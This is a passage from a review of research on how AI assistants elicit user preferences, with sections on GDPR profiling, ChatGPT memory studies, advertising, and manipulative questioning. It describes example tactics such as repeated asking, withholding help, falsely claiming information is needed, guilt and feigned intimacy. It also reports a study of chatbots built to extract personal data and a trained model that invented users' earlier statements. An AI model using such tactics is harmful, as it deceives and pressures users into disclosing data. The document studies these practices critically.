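A more recent system takes its probabilities from other people's preferences. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied how people want an assistant to explain things, for example with humour or with formal definitions. Their system, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then has five questions to work out what a new user wants. There are 15 possible features, and a user typically cares about two to four of them. In one example, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work.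 CAPE first asks both about conversational tone. It then asks the one who likes it about humour, and the one who dislikes it about formal definitions.

The researchers scored answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer from a model that has seen the user's whole profile. CAPE averaged 80.8 across medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning, compared with 68.5 for a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions.

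Answers written for the average user, without asking any questions, scored 75.5 on average. CAPE's five questions therefore added about five points, while the other model's five questions left users worse off than no questions in three of the four subjects. Five adaptive questions did about as well as six chosen at random, as long as the system could use each answer to infer the user's other preferences. Choosing adaptively therefore reduced the number of questions needed by only about one. Most of CAPE's success comes from its information about which preferences tend to occur together, which it can use even when it asks few questions.

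### Training a model to ask

Other researchers have tried to make the language model itself better at asking questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, by having it question another model that played the user. The training paired 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, with 110 invented people. GPT-4 used each person's description to write an ideal answer for them, while Mistral had to ask questions because it wasn't given the description.

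For each pairing used in training, Mistral held ten short conversations of up to three turns. The researchers kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable and trained Mistral on it. After two rounds of training, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of the tasks. The researchers also trained Mistral on its own final answers, because a model trained only to ask questions can lose the ability to answer and keep asking indefinitely.

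As a check, they swapped in replies from the wrong person. Training still made the ideal answer more probable, though the probabilities were much lower than with the right person's replies. So part of the improvement did not come from learning about the individual. The invented people had traits in common, so one person's love of cooking could help with an answer meant for another cook.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues borrowed an idea from diffusion models, image generators that learn to restore pictures hidden under noise. They took written profiles of film viewers and deleted one piece at a time, starting with the most specific. For each deleted piece, a large model wrote a question that would recover it. They then trained a smaller model to ask the right question for a partly emptied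 profile. Since the general facts were deleted last, the model learned to ask about them first, for instance about genre before directors and directors before special effects.

In conversations of up to ten questions with a simulated viewer, training raised the overlap in wording between the rebuilt profile and the true one from 0.40 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model got better at collecting facts about a viewer, but the test ended once the profile was done, so it didn't measure whether the viewer would get a better film recommendation.

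In reinforcement learning, a model generates many conversations, and training makes those that earn the highest reward more likely. Bose and colleagues found that this can produce a model that asks a fixed set of questions. In mathematics, the trained model asked every user the same questions whatever they answered. In a medical example, eight users with quite different preferences all got the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. The reward came only after the final answer, so training could not identify which questions had helped.

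Other attempts went better. *SpeakRL* (2025), for example, describes rewarding a model for both when it asks and what it asks, which led to more successful tasks and shorter conversations.

Pranav M R and colleagues provide the best evidence that such training helps people. They took long descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a model for the share of hidden details it recovered by asking questions. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the model recovered 27.7% of them before training and 78.2% after. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questioning, not just better guessing.

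Then 76 people used the trained and untrained models in a total of 456 rounds. In each round, they looked at a photograph, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked before the assistant produced an image. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of the 4.9 they answered with the untrained model, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the photograph. The drop in questions overstates how much work they were spared, because the trained model's questions were longer and drew longer replies. People read and wrote about 267 words of dialogue per round with the trained model, compared with 195 with the untrained one.

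These participants had the picture in front of them the whole time, so they knew what they wanted, whereas someone planning a holiday often doesn't. The trained model was also poor at deciding when to stop. With simulated users, its recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower when it made that decision itself than when it asked one question per hidden detail.

### Question budgets, vague words and repeated tasks

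One way round the stopping problem is to limit the number of questions in advance. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) reports on coding models trained under seven different limits. The first few questions improved accuracy most, and beyond a certain limit the friction of asking more outweighed the benefit. Within their limits, the models learned to ask more questions about the harder problems, where the description had several faults.

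A budget doesn't determine what to ask when the user's words are vague. If a teacher wants to sort essays by "originality", that could mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unexpected structure. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such a description "soft" and measure its softness by how many reasonable interpretations it allows. In their preliminary study, people broadly agreed on which descriptions were softer, and clarification changed their ratings systematically. Their system, AttriFy, asks questions while a description is too soft, then turns it into a small program that scores each essay. The user can inspect and reject the program.

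Softness has the same weakness as information gain, since two very different interpretations of "originality" may rank the same essay first. Holter and colleagues, who tried the system with 32 people, also warn that too much guidance can steer users towards particular interpretations.

Questions become easier to justify when the assistant will use the answer again. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, simulated a household robot that helps the same person over several days, with 12 chances to help per day. Before each one, the robot decides whether to act or to ask what the person is trying to do. The researchers scored it by

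*accuracy / (1 + questions per step)*

By this standard, a robot that never asks and helps correctly 60% of the time scores 0.6, and one that asks at every other step has to be right 90% of the time to match it. One version tested, a model prompted with examples of when to ask, was accurate largely because it asked so often. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, was also accurate but asked less, relying more on information it already had as the days went by.

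*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines when an answer's later uses justify asking for it now. If knowing a user's seat preference improves each flight booking by 0.05, and asking carries a penalty of 0.15, then no single booking justifies the question, and an assistant that considers only the current task will never ask. Over four bookings, though, the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the penalty. The paper's method adds up the expected benefit over future tasks, then subtracts the effort of answering and a penalty for the risk of disclosing the information.

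They tested it with 180 simulated users, each with 27 personal attributes, on ten tasks such as booking flights and choosing gifts. The net result in the table is the benefit minus both charges.

| Strategy | Questions per user | Benefit to tasks | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask if the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Ask if future tasks justify it | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
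| Ask what a language model ranks as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |

Asking about everything produced the best results on the tasks but the worst results overall. The gap between the two careful strategies is small enough to be due to chance. It was clearer over 20 tasks, among users who had at least one preference worth asking about only if it would be used repeatedly. For those users, taking future tasks into account added 0.26.

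The method also included a forecast of which kinds of task each user would bring. Replacing the forecast with the assumption that all kinds were equally likely made no measurable difference, so in this test the assistant didn't need the forecast to choose good questions.

### What the scores reward

A questioning method will tend to do more of whatever raises its score, and most of these scores don't penalize an extra question until the limit is reached.

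| Work | What raises the score | What an extra question costs |
|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | A more probable ideal answer | Nothing, up to three turns |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | A more complete profile | Nothing, up to ten questions |
| Bose and colleagues | An answer that fits the user better | Nothing, up to five questions |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | More missing details recovered | Nothing, up to one question per missing detail |
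| He and colleagues | More correct help | The same for every question |
| Wang and colleagues | Better results over many tasks | Effort, plus a charge for sensitive facts disclosed |

Only the last of these treats a question about someone's health differently from one about their seat. Information gain alone can favour the intrusive question. A traveller's income probably says something about their taste in flights, restaurants and hotels, so "What do you earn?" could provide more information about the whole person than "What would you like to spend per night?" A system designed to reduce its uncertainty about the whole profile would then ask about income first, unless its designer had excluded or penalised that question.

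Simulated users make the problem harder to notice. They don't find questions rude, and none of these simulations includes someone who answers and later wishes they hadn't. Some simulated users are also too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues let theirs elaborate on their answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could stand in for people fairly well on articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread.

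Pranav M R and colleagues simulated impatient users by having them stop answering at a random point. Models trained with these users did no better with impatient users than models trained with patient users. The researchers suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough, which a random cut-off can't reproduce.

Wang and colleagues tested their method without each of its two penalties, one for effort and one for disclosure. Without the effort penalty, the assistant asked 1.79 times as many questions and the net result fell by 0.26. Without the disclosure penalty, the risk from what users revealed rose from 0.058 to 0.092, but the extra sensitive information changed the benefit to the tasks by only 0.007.

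Even with both penalties, 39% of the questions were about things that made no difference to any of the ten tasks. For a comparison program that knew the answers and the future tasks in advance, the figure was 3%. The penalties did stop the assistant from collecting trivia such as a favourite colour. The language model in the fourth row of the first table learned the favourite colour every time it was missing.

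However, the penalty for disclosure applies only if the user reveals something, and the simulated users refuse every highly sensitive question. An intrusive question that the user refuses therefore incurs no greater penalty than a harmless one that takes the same effort, and the assistant can still ask it once to every user.

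## When questions and answers become a profile

An assistant that asks a traveller "What do you earn?" may be asking only to choose a suitable hotel, but the answer stays useful after the trip to the operator and anyone else who obtains it. Whether the assistant is profiling its user therefore depends on the wording of the question, but also on whether it needed the answer, how long it keeps it, where else the operator uses it, and what the assistant concludes from it.

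### What European law counts as profiling

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets the rules for personal data in the EU, including for foreign companies that offer services to people there. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". This includes predicting someone's health, economic situation, reliability, interests or personal preferences.

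By this definition, the Lisbon assistant is profiling its user even if it only chooses a room, because it is software that uses personal facts to predict the user's preferences. According to Mondaq's *A guide to GDPR profiling and automated decision making*, official guidelines confirm that the definition is very broad. Profiling in this sense is often lawful. Limits elsewhere in the regulation separate a helpful guess about a room from an evaluation that goes beyond the task.

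The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the main limits in Article 5. Under *purpose limitation*, a company must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Under *data minimisation*, it may process only the data those purposes require. Under *storage limitation*, it may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than they require. For example, a travel company booking a room needs to know how much the user will pay per night but not the user's income, and it has little reason to keep either figure once the user is home.

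Whether a question passes the minimisation test depends largely on how the company words its purpose. The income question fails if the purpose is "booking this trip", but almost any question would pass if the purpose is "understanding our customers", so it matters that the purpose must be specified.

A company can reuse data for a new purpose without fresh consent if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Under Article 6(4), it must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Using the hotel budget to suggest a restaurant on the same trip would clearly be compatible. Using it to price the person's insurance probably wouldn't be, since the purposes have little in common and the person could end up paying more.

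Article 9 gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Income isn't on the list, even though people dislike revealing it. The legal category of a fact is a poor guide to whether the assistant needs it for a task. A request for a halal breakfast or a step-free room may well fall under Article 9, because it can reveal religion or a disability, but the assistant can't book the right hotel without knowing this.

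### The setting an answer came from

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in 2004, called contextual integrity. Every social setting has norms about who may pass on what information, to whom and on what terms. In her account, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression but may not tell the patient's employer, even though the information is the same in both cases and was never a complete secret.

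A user might mention that a trip to Lisbon is for a wedding anniversary. The user would expect the assistant to tell the hotel, which might then offer a quieter room, but wouldn't expect the operator to tell a jeweller. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) applies the same reasoning to memory. It argues that someone who describes a symptom to a chatbot expects it to stay within that conversation, so storing it breaks a norm even if no other company sees it.

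The GDPR starts from the purpose the company has specified, while contextual integrity starts from what people in the setting expect, which a company can't rewrite in its privacy policy. But the norms for talking to an AI assistant are only a few years old. Some people treat a chatbot like a doctor, others like a search engine, and some would be annoyed if it forgot them. People will also come to expect assistants to store their symptoms if every assistant does so for long enough, and storing them would then no longer violate contextual integrity.

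### Four marks of a profile

Taken together, the law and Nissenbaum's test suggest four things to check.

| Mark | Eliciting a preference | Building a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Asks the price per night, which decides the room | Asks about income when a price would do |
| Retention | Keeps the answer for the trip, or for as long as the user wants | Keeps it indefinitely by default |
| Reuse | Consults it for a restaurant on the same trip | Consults it for an insurance quote |
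| Conclusions beyond the answer | Records "wants a room under €120" | Records "short of money" |

These marks are matters of degree, and one alone proves little. An assistant that remembers a nut allergy for years is retaining health data, but most users would want it to. Several marks together are stronger evidence of profiling. An operator that asks for a user's income without needing it, keeps the answer and uses it to sell insurance shows three of the marks, even if it never draws a conclusion the user would dispute.

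Conclusions that go beyond the user's answers are the easiest to miss, because no question or answer contains them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, warned that profiles generate new personal data that the person never communicated. It describes inference as the final stage of profiling. A bank, for instance, might find that customers who spend a long time abroad miss loan repayments more often, and then treat one customer's stay abroad as a sign of risk. The Council of Europe points out that the bank's conclusion about this customer is really a fact about the category. Similarly, travellers who want rooms under €120 may have lower incomes on average, but a particular traveller might be wealthy and prefer to spend the money on dinners.

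### Asking about income instead of price

In the earlier example, the assistant was 60% sure that its user wanted the modest hotel, and asking about the nightly budget was worth 2.4 points before subtracting the bother of answering. Suppose it asks about income instead, and that income predicts the right class of hotel 80% of the time. Acting on the prediction has an expected utility of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

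which is 1.2 better than guessing. If answering bothers the user as much as losing one point, the budget question is worth 1.4 and the income question 0.2. Both are above zero, so either would be worth asking alone. But once the assistant knows the budget, the income can't improve the booking at all.

The order changes when there is more to book. Suppose the trip also needs a flight and a restaurant, each with a modest and an upmarket option and the same odds and utilities as the hotel, and suppose the hotel budget doesn't help predict either choice. The budget question is still worth 2.4 before effort. Income predicts all three choices equally well, so asking about it is worth 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, and an assistant that ranks questions this way will ask about income first.

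The calculation still leaves out exposure, the expected harm from someone using an answer in a way the user wouldn't want. We can estimate it by multiplying the chance of such a use by the harm it would cause. Suppose the chance is 5% for any answer. Lenders, insurers and landlords could all use income information against the user, so we might set that harm at 40 points. A nightly hotel budget is much less useful to them, so we might set its harm at 4. The exposure is then 2 points for income and 0.2 for the budget.

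| What the assistant asks | Benefit to the trip | After effort | After effort and exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel budget | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Income | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Hotel, flight and restaurant budgets | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

When exposure is counted, asking about the hotel budget again scores higher than asking about income. The best choice is to ask about all three budgets, even though the user has to answer three questions instead of one. The three answers together would hint at the user's income, so their exposure is probably higher than the 0.6 points assumed here, but it would have to reach 3.6 points before the income question scored as well.

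To work out the value of a question, an assistant also needs to know how long its operator will keep the answer. If the operator deletes every answer after the trip, and this cuts the chance of misuse from 5% to 1%, the income question is worth 2.2 and the hotel budget question about 1.4, so the income question is again the more valuable of the two.

All the harm figures here are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because the harm may come years later, from a company the user has never dealt with. The operator also has a reason to set them low, because the reuse that harms the user may earn the operator money.

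### What ChatGPT stored about its users

The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the ChatGPT histories that 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, had obtained this way and donated to research. The histories of 65 of them contained memory entries, 2,050 in all.

The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "note that". They found one in only 84 cases, so they detected no request for 96% of the entries. OpenAI had disclosed on its help pages that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, though it also said it had trained ChatGPT not to do this with sensitive information.

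The researchers used GPT-4o to label the entries. It labeled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, most often about health. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one special-category entry. GPT-4o also labeled 52% of entries as containing psychological information, mostly wishes and goals but also feelings, plans and beliefs. One entry recorded a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions.

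These percentages are rough. A keyword search misses requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, use British spelling", so the true share of unrequested entries is probably somewhat below 96%. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on personal data and 93% of the time on psychological information. The annotators agreed with each other on personal data only 88% of the time.

The 28% figure is also probably too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. ChatGPT stores every entry under a user's account, so "User likes Nirvana" would qualify, as would the fear of failure.

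In a larger study published in September 2026, Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 memory updates in histories donated by 766 users from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and detected none behind 95.4% of the updates. This is close to the earlier result despite the different countries and languages, though their method would also miss requests phrased in unexpected words.

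Their figures on health need more caution. A language model labelled 41% of the entries as health disclosures but scored 82% of all entries as posing no privacy risk. So at least 1,608 of the 2,899 "health disclosures" posed no privacy risk by the model's own scoring. Most were facts such as an age or an occupation that the model treated as background to a health matter. The share of high-risk entries in memory (3.63%) was almost the same as the share of high-risk conversations (3.62%), although Zaman and Hoque write that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk information.

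The examples are more convincing than the percentages. A passing complaint could become a lasting trait in the profile, as in "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". Someone who mentions a cough in March may have recovered by April, but the entry has no end date.

OpenAI has since changed the system to use a background process called "dreaming", which draws on many conversations at once. By September 2026, the default was a "Memory Summary" that doesn't show individual entries, although users could switch back to the old version. Zaman and Hoque found no memory entries in the current data export either. Both studies therefore describe a system that most users no longer have, and researchers can't easily repeat them on the new one.

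### "The user said it freely"

The simplest defence of the operator keeping these entries is that the user shared the information freely. That defence depends on what the user said, how freely they said it, and whether telling an assistant something for one purpose permits the operator to keep it for others.

Dash and colleagues checked how closely the entries matched what users had written. On average, 84% of an entry's words also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories, and 47% appeared in the message that triggered the entry. Because the first figure counts matches with earlier memories, an early mistake could make a later one look well supported.

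An entry can also share words with a conversation but differ in meaning, so the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. In one weakly supported case, a user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That's a reasonable guess, but the request might have been for a friend's party.

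It is harder to judge whether people said it freely. Nobody forces a user to mention an illness, but mentioning it to get advice is different from agreeing to have it stored. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed as well as freely given. Users may not know that ChatGPT has stored something. When Zaman and Hoque tried it themselves, the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear.

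An answer to a question is also less spontaneous than a remark, even when the chatbot isn't built to extract personal details. If the Lisbon assistant won't continue until the user states their income, the user's consent is doubtful. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, anyone assessing consent must take "utmost account" of whether a service requires users to agree to data processing it doesn't need.

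The weakest step is from a user saying something to an assistant keeping it. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, was already suing Meta over its use of his data when he mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that his statement did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from other websites and apps, to target advertising at him. It also ruled that data minimisation forbids a company from pooling all the data it has on a person, including data the person supplied, for targeted advertising with no limit on time or type of data.

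If a public statement permits so little, a remark in a private conversation can hardly permit more. But the case concerned a social network and its advertising. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't forbid keeping what users say or ban all advertising based on it.

The defence works well for some entries, though it fails for the persistent cough. A user who writes "Remember that I'm vegetarian" has volunteered the fact, asked the assistant to keep it and knows what it is for. The defence is also fairly convincing for a harmless working preference that nobody asked the assistant to store, such as a liking for short answers, because the later use is close to the original one and a mistake does little damage.

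### What users gain from memory

Zaman and Hoque report that OpenAI justifies memory by saying users no longer have to introduce themselves from scratch. This benefit is real, because an assistant that stores an answer can avoid asking the same question on every later trip, as with the repeated flight bookings in Wang and colleagues' simulation.

Memory can reduce how much personal data an assistant collects. An assistant that has stored "up to €120 a night for work trips" has less reason to ask about income, employer or home. An entry like this is narrow enough for the user to check and correct, and it doesn't describe what kind of person the user is.

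Users could also get many answers while revealing less about themselves. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites messages before the user sends them, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They compared ChatGPT's replies to 36 messages with its replies to the rewritten versions, and human reviewers judged about nine in ten of the rewritten versions to be just as useful. But the test covered only one reply at a time, so it didn't measure how the assistant could help later by remembering that the user was trying to quit.

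### If the assistant may not ask

An operator could respond to this by forbidding its assistant to ask personal questions. The objection is that the assistant would silently infer the same facts, and the user would lose the chance to see what it was trying to learn.

The objection is right about what models can do. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had language models guess the location, age, income and other attributes of Reddit users from their comments. About 85% of GPT-4's first guesses matched the labels that human readers had given the same people. This figure measures agreement with the readers, not accuracy, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

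Dash and colleagues provide more recent evidence that building a profile doesn't require questions or a leading company's technology. After seeing examples from only five users, three open models small enough to run on a university's own servers imitated ChatGPT's memory. Human reviewers rated about four in five of the imitations they examined as highly similar to the originals. When two versions of one of these models wrote a memory for every message, rather than only those ChatGPT had picked, the share of memories containing sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. Anyone who holds a person's chat history can therefore build a profile from it later, whatever the assistant asked.

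A ban on questions alone would therefore achieve little. Personal questions can still be harmful, though, because every answer adds information that the assistant can use in later inferences. An assistant can only guess a user's income from the wording of a request, but it may get an exact figure by asking.

Users can't refuse an inference, and they can't correct its errors because they don't see it. If the Lisbon assistant sorts 1,000 users into income classes with 80% accuracy, it records the wrong class for 200 of them, and they have no reason to suspect it.

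A better rule would apply to what the assistant concludes about the user, however it reaches that conclusion. The GDPR already works this way, since its definition of profiling covers predicting a person's economic situation whether or not anyone asked about it. If an assistant shouldn't ask what a user earns, it shouldn't estimate it either. It can instead ask how much the user would like to spend per night.

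### Conversations and advertising

Operators can use people's answers to choose advertisements as well as to complete the task. OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT to users of its free plan and its cheaper "Go" plan. It says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that the current conversation, past chats and memory can all influence which advertisement a user sees. Someone asking about recipes, for example, might see an advertisement for meal kits. OpenAI says that the advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers, and that free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

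OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, lists the "context and intent" of the current conversation among the signals OpenAI uses. Advertisers can also describe the kinds of conversation in which they want their ads to appear. They don't see the conversations or any personal details, only total views and clicks. This keeps the data from spreading to other companies but doesn't prevent profiling, because OpenAI itself evaluates the user.

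If users turn off personalisation, OpenAI chooses advertisements from the current conversation alone, which reuses what they say without building a lasting profile. With personalisation on, the other marks of a profile also appear. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* describes a settings page that stores a list of the user's interests, based on how they respond to advertisements. Users can delete this list without deleting their chats.

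According to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026), ChatGPT's advertisements were due to reach Europe in late August. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that, under OpenAI's European privacy policy, personalised advertisements, which may draw on earlier chats, require the user's consent. For generic ones, which depend on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Personalised advertisements weren't available in the European Economic Area at first, which explains why Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that past chats and memories weren't used to choose the advertisements.

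Meta has gone further in combining its assistant with its other services. It announced in October 2025 that, starting that December, it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change initially excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea.

These arrangements change the value of a question for the operator. Asking "What would you like to spend per night?" helps the user, but the answer also identifies a customer with a budget and a date. A company that earns money from advertising therefore benefits from answers the task doesn't need. Duties of loyalty are meant to address this conflict of interest. OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but that promise doesn't cover which questions ChatGPT asks. There is no evidence here that advertising has influenced those questions.

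In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with their companion chatbots and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC did not accuse them of wrongdoing. In the EU, the Schrems ruling already limits how much data a company may pool for targeted advertising, and for how long.

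The EU is also revising the GDPR. In October 2026, member governments agreed on a negotiating position that would keep the current definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. If the final law keeps that definition, an assistant's inferences about an identifiable user will remain personal data, just like what the user tells it.

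## Questions that press people to disclose

A traveller who would rather not say what they earn can refuse to answer, but how easy that is depends on how the assistant asks and what it does next. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) calls this problem "interrogation", a term from the legal scholar Daniel Solove's 2006 list of ways to violate someone's privacy. It means unwanted questioning of a person who feels compelled to answer. The pressure itself is the harm, even if the user reveals nothing.

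A company that builds such pressure into a dialogue is using a deceptive design pattern, or dark pattern. Researchers first studied these patterns on web pages. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told a representative sample of American consumers that they now had an identity theft protection plan, and varied what people had to do to decline it. People who met mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely as a control group to keep the plan, and those who met aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Only the aggressive patterns caused a strong backlash, and less educated people were more susceptible to the mild ones. The experiment didn't measure disclosure, but it suggests that gentle pressure can work without making people angry.

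### How an assistant can apply pressure

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) describe how websites get people to hand over more data than they need to. Europe's data protection authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR through the Board. It was writing about buttons and pop-ups, but an assistant can do much the same with words.

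One pattern is repeated asking, which the EDPB calls "continuous prompting". For example, a website asks for a phone number at every login, even though the user has already refused, until the user is tired of refusing. Similarly, the Lisbon assistant might ask what the user earns, and the user replies, "I'd rather not say". The assistant then lists two hotels and adds, "And roughly what is your income?", although nothing has changed since the user declined. Asking again is reasonable if something has changed, for instance if the user now wants to pay in instalments and the lender requires the figure.

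An assistant can also withhold help until it gets an answer. For example, a user asks for a quiet room, and the assistant replies, "I've found three. Tell me your age and your job and I'll show you." The assistant already has the list, so the answers can't improve the results. By contrast, an assistant that says "I need your dates before I can search" is stating a real requirement.

A false claim that information is needed is harder to spot, because users often don't know what a task requires. Suppose a user asks whether a hotel has a lift and the assistant replies, "To check that, I need to know about your medical condition," even though it only needs to look up the hotel. In the EDPB's example, a website asks for a phone number "for account security" when it could send a code by email.

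Making users feel guilty is a form of what the EDPB calls "emotional steering", which means using words or images to make people feel rewarded or punished. One of its examples is a site that asks people for their location by writing "Hey, a lone wolf, are you?" In the Lisbon case, the user might say, "I'd rather keep my family out of this," and the assistant might answer, "After all the work I've put into your trip, I thought you trusted me."

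An assistant can also press users to disclose by feigning intimacy, so that they feel close to it. Suppose a user who wants help choosing a hotel mentions that the trip follows a divorce, and the assistant says, "I went through that last year, and talking about it helped. What happened between you two?" The assistant has never been divorced, and the choice of hotel doesn't depend on the answer.

Finally, some questions only prolong the conversation. For example, a user writes, "That's everything, thanks. Goodnight," and the assistant replies, "Before you go, what's the best holiday you've ever had?" Asking "Shall I book the airport transfer too?" would also keep the user there, but it offers something they may need.

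The EDPB also objects to showing an "Are you sure?" pop-up when people skip a field, because people who fill it in don't have to confirm anything. This makes refusing harder than answering. An assistant does the same if it accepts "€40,000 a year" without comment but asks for a reason when the user declines to answer.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) points out that manipulative behaviour can also arise unintentionally, through a model's training or personalisation.

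### A trial of four questioning styles

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, studied chatbots built to collect personal data. They randomly assigned each of 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four questioning styles with three open models. Participants talked about any topic they liked and learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

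The ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal information. The direct ones asked for it openly. The benefit-first ones dealt with the user's request before asking. The reciprocal ones did this too, but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and were meant to assure users of confidentiality.

Software then counted the personal facts in each conversation, using 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. The last column of the table comes from a separate check, in which the researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details.

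| Style | Personal data disclosed | Trust, compared with ordinary chatbots | People confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least | – | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Lower | 16 |
| Benefit-first | Most (no significant difference from direct) | Lower | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than ordinary, less than the other two | No significant difference | 4 |

The reciprocal chatbots collected significantly less data than the direct and benefit-first ones, although Zhan and colleagues call the social strategies "the most effective" in their abstract. But people trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones, considered them less of a privacy risk than the other data-seeking ones, and seldom reported lying to them. The researchers don't report how many true facts each style obtained, so it isn't clear which would be most useful to someone collecting data.

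To check for lies, the researchers compared what people told the chatbots with the details they had given Prolific, the recruitment website. Among the people sampled who admitted giving false data, the researchers could check 41, and 40 of them had done so. The number for the ordinary chatbots is low partly because they rarely asked for anything people might lie about.

The researchers found discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19% of those with the benefit-first ones. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another wanted advice on changing jobs and expected questions about their skills, but a benefit-first chatbot asked for their name and age. The reciprocal chatbots asked questions closer to what people had come to discuss. Nobody reported discomfort with these chatbots, though a few participants found the stories about other people inauthentic.

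The largest model collected more data than the two smaller ones. It tended to ask several personal questions at once, and people felt it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy.

### Conversation compared with a form

Zhan and colleagues also report that over 90% of people disclosed personal data to the data-seeking chatbots, compared with 24% who did so on a form. The form was offered to another 50 people, who could fill it in to make a promised chat more personal. Twelve of them entered something, and four of those twelve gave false information.

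The researchers compared this group with only two of the chatbots, chosen because they were the most successful at getting people to disclose. Both used the largest model. With the benefit-first chatbot, 39 of 40 people (97.5%) disclosed something, as did 40 of 43 (93%) with the reciprocal one.

The gap is large, but we can't attribute all of it to conversation. People given the form were told that answering was optional and could skip it with one click, while the chatbots could keep asking. People also reveal things unasked when they explain a problem. The researchers don't give the equivalent percentage for the ordinary chatbots, so we can't tell how many people would have disclosed something in any chat.

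The chatbots got much richer answers than the form. Three people answered the form's open question, and one wrote, "I like country music." Someone who asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up telling it that they had met their partner at 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage.

### Comfort is weak evidence

A developer who dropped every questioning style users complained about would have kept the reciprocal chatbots in this trial. These chatbots were designed to collect personal data and asked for it about as often as the direct ones. Yet people did not rate their requests as significantly less relevant or justified than those of the ordinary chatbots.

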